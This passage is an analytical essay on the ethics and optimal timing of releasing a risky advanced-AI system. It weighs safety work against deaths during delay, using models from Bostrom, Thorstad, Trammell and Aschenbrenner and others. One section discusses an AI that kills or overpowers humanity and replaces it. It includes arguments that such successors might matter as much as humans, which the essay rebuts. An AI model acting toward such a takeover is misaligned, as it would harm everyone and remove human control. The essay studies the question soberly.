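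Thomas proves that anyone who accepts these principles and has a complete view about cases without risk is also committed to a view about every risky case. For example, someone who maximises total welfare must maximise the expected total, while someone who maximises average welfare must maximise the expected total divided by the expected number of people. The latter generally isn't the same as maximising the expected average.

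Thomas then applies the principles to a version of the asymmetry that is "wide", because it favours better lives whoever lives them, and "hard", because good extra lives can't justify a cost to people who exist anyway. When comparing two options, we consider:

- the effects on people who exist under both options;
- the difference in welfare between equal numbers of the people who exist under only one option;
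- the welfare of any extra people in the larger population, but only if their lives would be bad.

Under uncertainty, we replace the numbers and totals with their expected values. In the running example, suppose that a successful release leads to 1,000 later people, that its timing determines who all of them are, and that ten more years of work would also raise their level from 5 to 8.

| | Release now | Wait ten years |
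|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 93% |
| Expected number of later people | 800 | 930 |
| Expected total of their well-being | 4,000 | 7,440 |

We first compare 800 expected people under each policy. Their total is 4,000 if the society releases now and 6,400 if it waits, so waiting is better by 2,400 for this group. The other 130 expected people would have good lives but add nothing to this advantage. On the total view, waiting would have an advantage of 3,440 for later people.

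If waiting only raised the chance of survival, and later people were at level 8 under both policies, the 2,400 would also disappear. Only the interests of people alive now would then matter, though these could still favour waiting, since extinction would kill everyone. On a "soft" version of the asymmetry, the generations who might follow could justify some sacrifice by the living without requiring it. On a "narrow" version, the society would have no duty to give later people level 8 instead of level 5, because the people at level 5 would have good lives that couldn't have been better.

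This makes an enormous difference when the future could be very large. Thomas mentions a possible 10^16 future people. A one-in-a-million chance of that many lives is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. The hard view gives that chance no value if the lives would be good, but gives the lives full weight if they would be bad on balance. Thomas can therefore say that the long-run future remains important even for people who accept the asymmetry. Many views that include the asymmetry would support sacrifices now to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

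### Why humanity's survival might matter anyway

Some philosophers who doubt that we have reason to create happy people still think that extinction would be terrible. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler suspects that in both cases many of us would lose confidence in the value of what we do. Medical research, scholarship and the arts seem worthwhile partly because other people will continue them.

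If Scheffler is right, living people have an interest in humanity's survival that doesn't end with their own deaths. Even someone who will die during a ten-year delay would therefore benefit from a lower release risk. But this benefit is unlikely to make up for losing many years of life in most cases. Scheffler's reason also depends on what people value now, and some might care less about successors if they expected to live for a thousand years.

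Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) gives a reason to preserve humanity that depends less on our attitudes. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is a fitting response to that value. We can value a language or a species this way without believing that more speakers or animals are always better. His argument fits his view of procreation, because the reason to preserve humanity is not a reason to benefit each of the people who would otherwise never exist.

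Both arguments give the society a reason to value the fall in release risk from 20% to 7%, even if it is neutral about extra happy lives. But neither implies that the loss from extinction grows in proportion to the number of lives prevented, so it is hard to weigh that reduction in risk against the roughly 620 million deaths during the delay.

Ordinary people may share some of these concerns. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people prefer a long human history with few people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years. The researchers take this as evidence that people value humanity's continuation apart from the welfare it contains.

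### What people say about happy lives and extinction

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether people share the neutrality about adding happy lives that philosophers often treat as common sense. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants rated how much better or worse the world would become with one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and an extremely unhappy one 3.08. These scores are about equally far from the midpoint, so the average participant was not neutral about happy lives and did not give more weight to miserable ones.

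A second experiment, with 369 participants, varied the size of the existing population. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world of ten billion neutral people, while adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14 in those same worlds. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by the economist Dean Spears in which participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both the child's future happiness and future suffering would be relevant to the decision, while 15% thought that only suffering would be.

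These answers are evidence against the claim that nearly everyone finds neutrality obvious. They don't show whether people think we are required to create happy lives, because participants judged only whether the world would be better. Someone could answer 7 and still think couples are free to remain childless. The added people were also at the extremes of the happiness scale, so we can't infer what participants would think about adding an ordinarily happy life.

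In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a comparison that Parfit devised. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or second difference was greater. If extinction is especially bad because it prevents all later generations, the second difference should be greater. They tried five versions of the question with 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater.

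| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

In a sample of 196 Oxford students, the figure rose from 37% in the first version to 77% in the last.

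The first row is what we would expect if most people cared only about the victims of the catastrophe. But a one-paragraph reminder about the future changed many answers, which suggests that participants had overlooked later generations rather than considered them and given them no weight. The infertility version is the closest to Scheffler's scenario and to Parfit's thousand-year lives. It raised the share substantially in Britain, but the smaller increase in the United States was not statistically significant.

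More recent surveys suggest that people have several reasons for thinking extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In the three studies that asked whether extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, between 66% and 70% of participants said yes, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. But when 251 Americans ranked eight social goals, they put reducing the risk of extinction sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

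## Speed and safety when all possible lives count

The Americans who ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight social goals would rank it much higher if they accepted the total view, because extinction could prevent so many later lives. But the total view also seems to give us an enormous reason to hurry, since far fewer people live than could in each year without an advanced civilisation. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) set out both arguments and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

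### What a second of delay costs

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each moment before humanity spreads to other stars wastes lives that someone could have lived. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, from three rough figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
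- A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10^38 people at a time. If each lives for a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

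Anyone who doubts that simulated people would have lives at all can use Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives. It is hard to think of any charity that could do as much good as bringing this future forward by one second.

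### Why safety wins anyway

Bostrom replies that galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses one billionth of the future's value. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves, in expectation, one hundredth of that value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

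The number of lives per second is the same on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out. The answer is the same for 10^29 lives as for ten trillion, because only the length of the delay relative to the future matters. In the running example, waiting ten years cuts the release risk by 13 percentage points. On these assumptions, that reduction would be worth waiting 130 million years for.

Bostrom assumes that the later lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, as on the total view. He thinks the conclusion holds even if only a significant part of what is good adds up this way. He also allows for some discounting of later benefits, but not much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion-year future has the same weight as a hundred undiscounted years, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay.

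On the total view, a delay that only changes when things happen loses no value. This delay would lose some, because the stars won't burn out any later if we start using them later.

Bostrom summed up the lesson for utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" He thought that anyone who counts only people already alive would have to give speed much more weight, because those people might die during a delay.

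### When to stop waiting

It might seem that a society following this maxim should wait forever, since each year of safety work lowers the release risk a little further. But something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Let *h* be the background hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction from everything other than the release, and suppose that a successful release would remove these dangers for good. If the society waits *t* years, the chance that humanity survives the wait and the release then succeeds is

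*P*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the release risk at that date. In the running example, *q* starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which is a continuous rate *r* of 0.105.

Waiting slightly longer lowers the release risk at the rate *r* × *q*. It also exposes humanity to the hazard *h*, which matters only if the release would have succeeded, so the cost is *h* × (1 − *q*). The society should wait as long as the gain is greater than the cost, and release when the two are equal. That happens when

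*q* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the society should release when the risk has fallen to 0.94%, after about 29 years. The chance of eventual success is then 96.2%, compared with 80% for an immediate release and 92.1% after ten years. Here is how the answer changes with the background hazard:

| Background hazard per year | Release when the risk reaches | Years of waiting | Chance of success |
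|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 | 99.99% |
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 29 | 96.2% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 | 84.4% |
| 2.6% | 20% | 0 | 80% |

The first three rows correspond to published estimates. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites evidence that the yearly hazard to humanity from natural disasters is below 1 in 870,000. For the hazard from human activity, it uses 0.1%, a figure often quoted from the economist Nicholas Stern. The 0.003% figure comes from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) and covers natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage.

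These estimates differ by a factor of almost 900, but the recommended waits differ only by a factor of three. Within this range, a tenfold increase in the hazard shortens the wait by about 22 years. So a planner can be very unsure about the background hazard and still be confident that the right delay is decades long.

The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula. If it were 40% instead of 20%, the society would still release at a risk of 0.94%, but it would take about seven more years to get there. If safety work were slower and cut the risk by only 5% a year, the society should accept a higher release risk of 1.9% and wait about 46 years to reach it. If the work cut the risk by less than 0.4% a year, waiting would be pointless, because the background danger would build up faster than the release became safer.

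Astronomical waste matters little by itself under this approach. If there is no background hazard and the only loss from each year of waiting is one year out of a billion, the society should release after about 160 years, when the risk is about one in 100 million.

The model assumes that success ends all other dangers. If it removed only half of the background hazard, only that half would count against waiting, and the best delay would be about 36 years instead of 29. The model also assumes that whoever decides cares about humanity as a whole. A government that puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, and cares about that as much as others care about extinction, would release after eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. A new safety technique could make the outcome worse if it lowered the risk just enough to tempt such a government to release at once, when a few more years might have produced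 an agreement to wait.

### Other dangers during the wait

McAleese separates "state risks", which accumulate as long as we remain vulnerable, from "step risks", which come all at once with a particular event, such as the arrival of a new technology. The release in the running example is a step risk. McAleese guesses that a year of research would cut the risk from advanced AI by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the yearly state risk of 0.003%. McAleese thinks that if there were no other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

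That shows waiting would lose little, but it doesn't give us a reason to wait so long. In the running example, the release risk falls to 0.03% after 62 years, and from then on another year of work removes less danger than the year itself adds. By McAleese's own figures, researchers would finish the work in about fifty years.

Step risks from other technologies are a much better reason for speed. McAleese takes estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes and 1 in 50 from other human causes. These total about 8%. Spread evenly over a century, that is slightly under 0.1% a year, so the 29-year answer is about right if Ord's estimates are correct.

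But dangers of this kind may not arrive evenly. Suppose a biological technology with a 1-in-30 chance of causing extinction will arrive on a known date unless a successful release comes first. Apart from that, the only background hazard is the 0.003% a year from state risks. If the biological technology will arrive in twenty years, the society does best to release just before then, which gives a 97.5% chance of success, compared with 96.5% if it faces the biological danger first and then finishes the safety work. If the technology will arrive in ten years, releasing before then gives only a 93.0% chance, so the society should face the biological danger first. The case for getting ahead of another technology therefore depends on how much safety work the society can do before it arrives.

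We might avoid the choice by slowing the other dangerous technology and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines. McAleese recommends this policy, which Bostrom called "differential technological development". It requires a lot of cooperation, which a long delay could make harder. For example, computer hardware may become so cheap that many small groups can build the dangerous system. We have assumed that the release risk falls steadily, but in that case it would not, because the most careless group might release the system first.

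### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general argument for speed. They suppose that the yearly hazard depends on how advanced our technology is. It may be higher today than a century ago because we have nuclear weapons, and it may fall once we have better defences. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period in between the "time of perils". If we must pass through it to reach safety, moving faster means fewer years in danger. At 0.1% a year, a fifty-year passage carries a total risk of about 5%, and a twenty-five-year passage about half that.

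Stopping would be worse than either. If technology stood still at today's level, the hazard would never fall, and a catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually. Going back to the world of 1924 wouldn't help much, since we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe will happen at any speed. So on this model, speeding up all technology together either improves the chance of long-term survival or leaves it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their main simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead skips a decade with a total risk of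 1.1% and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument applies only when everything speeds up together. If safety measures improve on their own schedule, faster progress in dangerous technologies can reduce the chance of survival, in one example to zero. The argument is also much weaker when the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. If each introduction carries a one-time risk, like a turn of Russian roulette, introducing technologies faster brings the outcome sooner without changing the odds.

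The running example involves both kinds of danger. If the society could fit 29 years of safety work into 19, it would avoid ten years of background hazard, or about one percentage point of risk. This is the kind of acceleration Trammell and Aschenbrenner have in mind. If it released after 19 years with the work unfinished, it would avoid the same background risk but raise the release risk from 0.9% to 2.7%. Anyone who cites their result in favour of an early release has to show that safety work will speed up as well.

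### Does progress bring the end nearer?

Ord raises a different doubt about speed in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If all progress, including moral and political progress, came a year earlier, people in almost every later year would be better off, because life gets better over time. But this doesn't settle what happens in the final year.

Suppose humanity has ten periods left, with values rising steadily from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If we skip ahead by one period and the end date stays the same, we lose the period worth 1 and gain one worth 11, so the total rises to 65. If progress causes the end, the end also comes one period sooner, so we only lose the period worth 1 and the total falls to 54. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album where each song is better than the last. We reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

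Faster progress wouldn't change the date of the Sun's death or an asteroid impact, but it would bring forward a nuclear war or the discovery of a technology that soon kills everyone. Ord argues that historians can't settle whether faster progress is good by showing that past progress improved people's lives. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, or conclude that progress is bad. If advancing every field together turned out to be bad but advancing some fields was good, advancing only the remaining fields would be even worse.

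This also affects Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost per second of delay, which assumes a fixed end date. If humanity's future will end because of something it eventually invents, starting a year later also means ending a year later, and the delay wastes no stars that we would otherwise have used. The impersonal case for haste, which already had little weight against safety, then rests only on the dangers of waiting.

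Most of the disagreement between the Forethought essay and Trammell and Aschenbrenner comes from their different assumptions about danger. In Ord's pessimistic case, a particular invention is certain to kill us, so we gain nothing by reaching it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider dangers that we can leave behind. A release that may fail, but becomes safer with work, falls between the two.

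### Is lowering the risk worth so much?

Bostrom gets ten million years per percentage point by assuming that humanity will probably last a billion years if it survives this danger. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In this model, the future's expected value is only that of four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

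On this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the same risk returns in the next. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by one percentage point this century is worth about five years, instead of ten million. So if the risk will persist, the higher we think it is, the less we gain from each percentage point we remove this century.

Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. If value doesn't grow, but the risk falls by a tenth in every century, the gain is only five-ninths of a century.

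Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that writers hide this problem by talking about the total risk over all of history. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million of them. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. A reduction that sounds trivial may therefore require making the world far safer for millions of centuries.

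Ignoring other dangers makes particular projects look better too. One published estimate put the cost of a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000 when he assumes a 20% chance of extinction per century from all causes, and $35,000 to $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

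If the time of perils hypothesis is true, most of the lost value is restored, as Thorstad acknowledges. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, the future is worth about 6,400 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, we will probably not survive it, and the future is worth only about 120 centuries. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that such a fall is coming. In the running example, we assumed that a successful release would cause it, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

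If we drop that assumption, humanity faces a 20% risk per century both before and after the release. The future then lasts about 450 years on average, and each year of delay uses up about 0.2% of it. If we ignore the value of the years before the release, the same formula implies that the society should release at a risk of 2.1%, after about 22 years. Counting those years would lengthen the optimal wait. Thorstad's doubts therefore don't favour an early release, because a short future lowers the value of releasing sooner as well as the value of safety.

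The doubts matter more when we compare later generations with people alive now. Four centuries at today's birth rate would contain about 52 billion births. Cutting the release risk by 13 percentage points would therefore save nearly seven billion future lives in expectation, about eleven times the number of people who would die during a ten-year delay. Someone who gave extra weight to existing people could still reasonably reject the delay on these numbers, but no plausible extra weight would justify rejecting it on Bostrom's.

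*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply that defends the original argument, cites an estimate of 10^52 future people. With numbers this large, the case for safety doesn't require confidence that the danger will pass. If there is a 1% chance that a successful release would cut the risk to one in a million per century, the future is worth about 10,000 centuries in expectation, rather than four. It seems hard to justify a probability much lower than 1% for a technology powerful enough to transform the world. But the case for safety would then rest mainly on an unlikely possibility, which makes it much weaker than Bostrom's original argument suggested.

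### If AI replaced humanity

We have assumed so far that nothing of value follows a failed release. That is right for an asteroid that kills every living thing, but it may be wrong for advanced AI. A system that killed or permanently overpowered humanity could build a civilisation and spread to other stars. If its members were conscious and had good lives, the total view would have to count them, because it values welfare regardless of whose it is. The objection is that people who cite astronomical waste as a reason to delay AI implicitly give special weight to the human species.

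We can put the objection into the timing rule. Let *s* be the value of the future after a failed release, as a share of its value after a successful one. We have assumed that *s* is zero. In general, the society should release when

*q* = *h* / (*h* + *r*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

With a background hazard of 0.1%, the results are:

| Value of a future under AI (*s*) | Release when the risk reaches | Years of waiting |
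|---|---|---|
| −100% (as bad as success is good) | 0.47% | 36 |
| 0 | 0.94% | 29 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 22 |
| 90% | 9.4% | 7 |
| 95.3% or more | 20% | 0 |

So the objection has to be very strong to justify immediate release. Even if we expected AI successors to achieve half as much value as humanity, the society should wait 22 years. Any delay would be unjustified only if we expected a future under AI to be at least 95% as good as one under humanity.

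Supporters of the objection say we know almost nothing about such a civilisation, so it might as easily be better than ours as worse. They add that developers will shape AI systems using human writing and feedback, and that many philosophers think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Preferring human successors without evidence would then be a prejudice in favour of our own species.

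But ignorance doesn't make the two sides equal. We know that human beings can have good lives and often want others to have them too. A civilisation of machines might have no conscious members, or might have many and not care how they feel. McAleese argues that beneficial goals make up a tiny fraction of all the goals an AI system could have, so a system with a random goal is very unlikely to be beneficial. Real systems won't have random goals, but if a release destroys humanity, the attempt to give them good goals has already failed. That seems a good reason to expect *s* to be well below 95%, though not to assume it is zero.

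Supporters of the objection also compare a takeover to the way each generation dies and leaves the world to the next. The comparison may suit the total view, but it misdescribes what people lose. Parents usually want their children to succeed them, and the children share much of their culture and values and don't kill them. Someone who thinks, as Frick does, that humanity is valuable for its own sake also has a reason to resist replacement, even by happier beings. That reason isn't utilitarian, so the objection does show that some opponents of haste rely on more than the total view.

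### Going extinct and being extinct

People who agree that we should avoid "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, biological or not. Under such definitions, AI systems could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Torres says this would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone.

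Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction by which of these is supposed to be bad. On "further-loss" views, being extinct is bad in addition to any suffering or early death that the process involves. Examples include astronomical waste and Henry Sidgwick's claim that if everyone chose not to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although nobody would die early. Other further-loss views are based on the end of art and science, or on the fact that everyone who has already died would be forgotten. Some of these losses might be smaller if AI successors carried on our projects.

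Some people hold instead that it would be better if humans were extinct, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Nearly all of them still oppose killing anyone to bring this about. They would see a violent takeover by machines as a terrible way to reach a better state, and that state might not be better if the machines could suffer.

On an "equivalence" view, which Torres accepts with some qualifications, extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while humanity is going extinct. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the resulting extinction would not be bad. A catastrophe that killed more than eight billion people would be the worst possible, and Torres thinks knowing that nobody would survive could add a despair that other disasters don't cause. But it would be equally bad whether machines or nothing came afterwards.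 Someone with this view can therefore ignore *s* and the potential for billions of years of life among the stars, and compare only the people a failed release would kill with those who would die while the society waited.

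## Speed and safety when only existing people count

If we compare only the people a failed release would kill with the people who would die during the wait, we have a reason to hurry that the total view doesn't provide. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers utilitarians whose duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist later. In principle, that includes everyone born over the next billion years. But a footnote raises the non-identity problem. Our choices make hardly anyone born later better or worse off, and on this view it doesn't matter in itself which people come to exist. That leaves people alive now, and embryos and foetuses that may become people, so the calculation covers about eight billion lives instead of 10^23 or more.

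How much speed matters to people now alive depends on whether any of them could live to see an advanced civilisation. If none could, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom thought this would be a terrible disaster, but on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk wouldn't override every other aim. If some might live that long, they could gain an enormous amount, and he thought it unwise to put the chance that some will below 1%. It would then matter both that humanity survives and that people now alive live long enough to benefit, and the second aim requires speed.

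### Surgery or roulette

Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom quantified this balance. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of death that soon adds up. Operating now could be sensible, as could waiting a while for a better surgeon. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used to describe building superintelligence, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, while everyone alive today will eventually die without the technology.

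The comparison suits individuals better than humanity as a whole, for which a risky release is closer to roulette. Each of us will probably die within decades, but humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes is about 0.1% or less, by the estimates in the previous section.

If a successful release would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that now occur each day, each month of delay results in roughly five million deaths. A failed release would kill about eight billion people. Each percentage point of risk that a release fails therefore adds 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in fifteen months. On the total view, by contrast, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify ten million years of delay.

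### Now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate release with no release at all. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful release, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the release risk, an immediate release raises life expectancy when

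(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit is much lower if the technology brings smaller benefits. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

A society that can make the technology safer has no reason to accept a risk anywhere near 97%. At that level of risk, releasing it now is barely better than never releasing it, and waiting to make it safer may be much better than either.

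### The best time to release

Let *m*₀ be a person's hazard rate of death before the release and *m*₁ the rate after a success. Bostrom sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. The release risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *q* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the society releases at that point, an average person can expect to live for another

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *q*) / *m*₁

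years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the release. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting slightly longer lowers the release risk at the rate *r* × *q*, and a successful release is worth 1/*m*₁ years. The person also lives through the extra time itself. On the other side, the person may die before the release at the rate *m*₀, which costs 1/*m*₁ years if the release would have succeeded. The society should stop waiting when the gains equal the cost:

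*rq* / *m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *q*) / *m*₁

This happens when the release risk has fallen to

*q* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and solving for the time gives Bostrom's formula:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the society should release immediately.

In the running example, *r* is 0.105, so the society should release when the risk falls to 18.6%. The risk starts at 20%, so this takes about eight months. If it started at 50%, the best wait would be 9.4 years, and if it started at 5%, there would be no reason to wait. Even with a starting risk of 95%, which passes the now-or-never test, the society should wait more than fifteen years.

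An early release is best when safety work is either very slow or very fast, because waiting for very slow work gains little and very fast work is soon done. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is zero if the work cuts the risk by 1% a year, eight months at 10%, 2.6 years at 50% and 1.3 years at 90%.

### Eight months against 29 years

On the impersonal rule in the previous section, the same society, with the same starting risk and rate of safety work, should wait about 29 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.94%. The waits differ because the two rules count different people. The impersonal threshold was *h* / (*h* + *r*), where *h* is humanity's background hazard, which we have put at 0.1% a year. Because *m*₁ is so small, the threshold here is almost the same formula with *h* replaced by one person's chance of dying, which we have put at 2.5% a year. Individual deaths count for little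 on the impersonal rule because others carry on when one person dies.

Here is what each wait means for an average living person and for humanity:

| Wait | Release risk | Expected remaining life of a person now alive | Chance that humanity survives and the release succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 81.3% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 years | 92.1% |
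| 29 years | 0.94% | 692 years | 96.2% |

Waiting eight months instead of releasing immediately adds less than a year to life expectancy, so someone who cares only about existing people could reasonably do either. Waiting 29 years instead of eight months reduces existing people's expected remaining life by 38%. Waiting ten years reduces it by about 9% and achieves nearly three-quarters of the 29-year wait's extra safety.

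However, the eight-month figure relies on a questionable assumption that the death rate is a constant 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies that about 200 million of the people now alive will die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people are young or middle-aged. If we use 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the running example is about eleven years. That is slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but 0.8% is a much better guide to the next decade than 2.5%. So even if only existing people count, the society should probably wait about ten years. This is still far less than 29 years, but the gap between the two views is smaller than the original comparison suggests.

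### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
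| Life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These figures all use the death rate of 2.5%, so a more realistic rate would lengthen the waits.

Discounting favours delay because most of the benefit of a successful release lies in the distant future. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years expected today are worth about 18. A successful release then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. But if life after the release would be much better as well as longer, discounting has the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

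Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, pointing out that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He uses an estimate from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. With this estimate, the society waits 1.1 years, until the release risk is 17.9%.

Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that people might live far longer. But even if success gave everyone an infinitely long life, the best wait in the basic model would only fall from eight months to about five months, because a longer life is also a reason to make the release safer. A smaller figure would change the wait much more. The best wait would be about five years if people could expect another 100 years after a success, and about eleven years if they could expect 60.

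The model also assumes that everyone receives the longer life. People who can't afford the treatment, or whose country doesn't provide it, would face the same 20% risk of death from an immediate release but would benefit much less. Bostrom acknowledges that the benefits might be uneven but mostly leaves this out of his analysis.

### Uneven progress and safety tests

Safety work may reduce the risk faster at some times than at others. Before a powerful system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have built it, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress soon after the system is built, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

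If the risk starts at 20% in this scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, so the exact lengths are only illustrative too. But if he is right that safety work is most productive just after the system is ready, a pause at that point is worth more than an earlier one of the same length. It may even be worth speeding up the earlier stage to get there sooner, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

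The best pause also depends on what else affects death rates. If they doubled once the system was ready, perhaps because people used similar systems to make weapons, the 1.3-year pause would shrink to under seven months. If medicine advanced without the release, the best pause could be much longer. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to release the system in 50 years' time.

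This possibility could overturn the case for speed, and a commenter in the paper's forum discussion complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine, or better ways of freezing people for later revival, would favour a longer wait. But he noted that longevity research has made slow progress so far, and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

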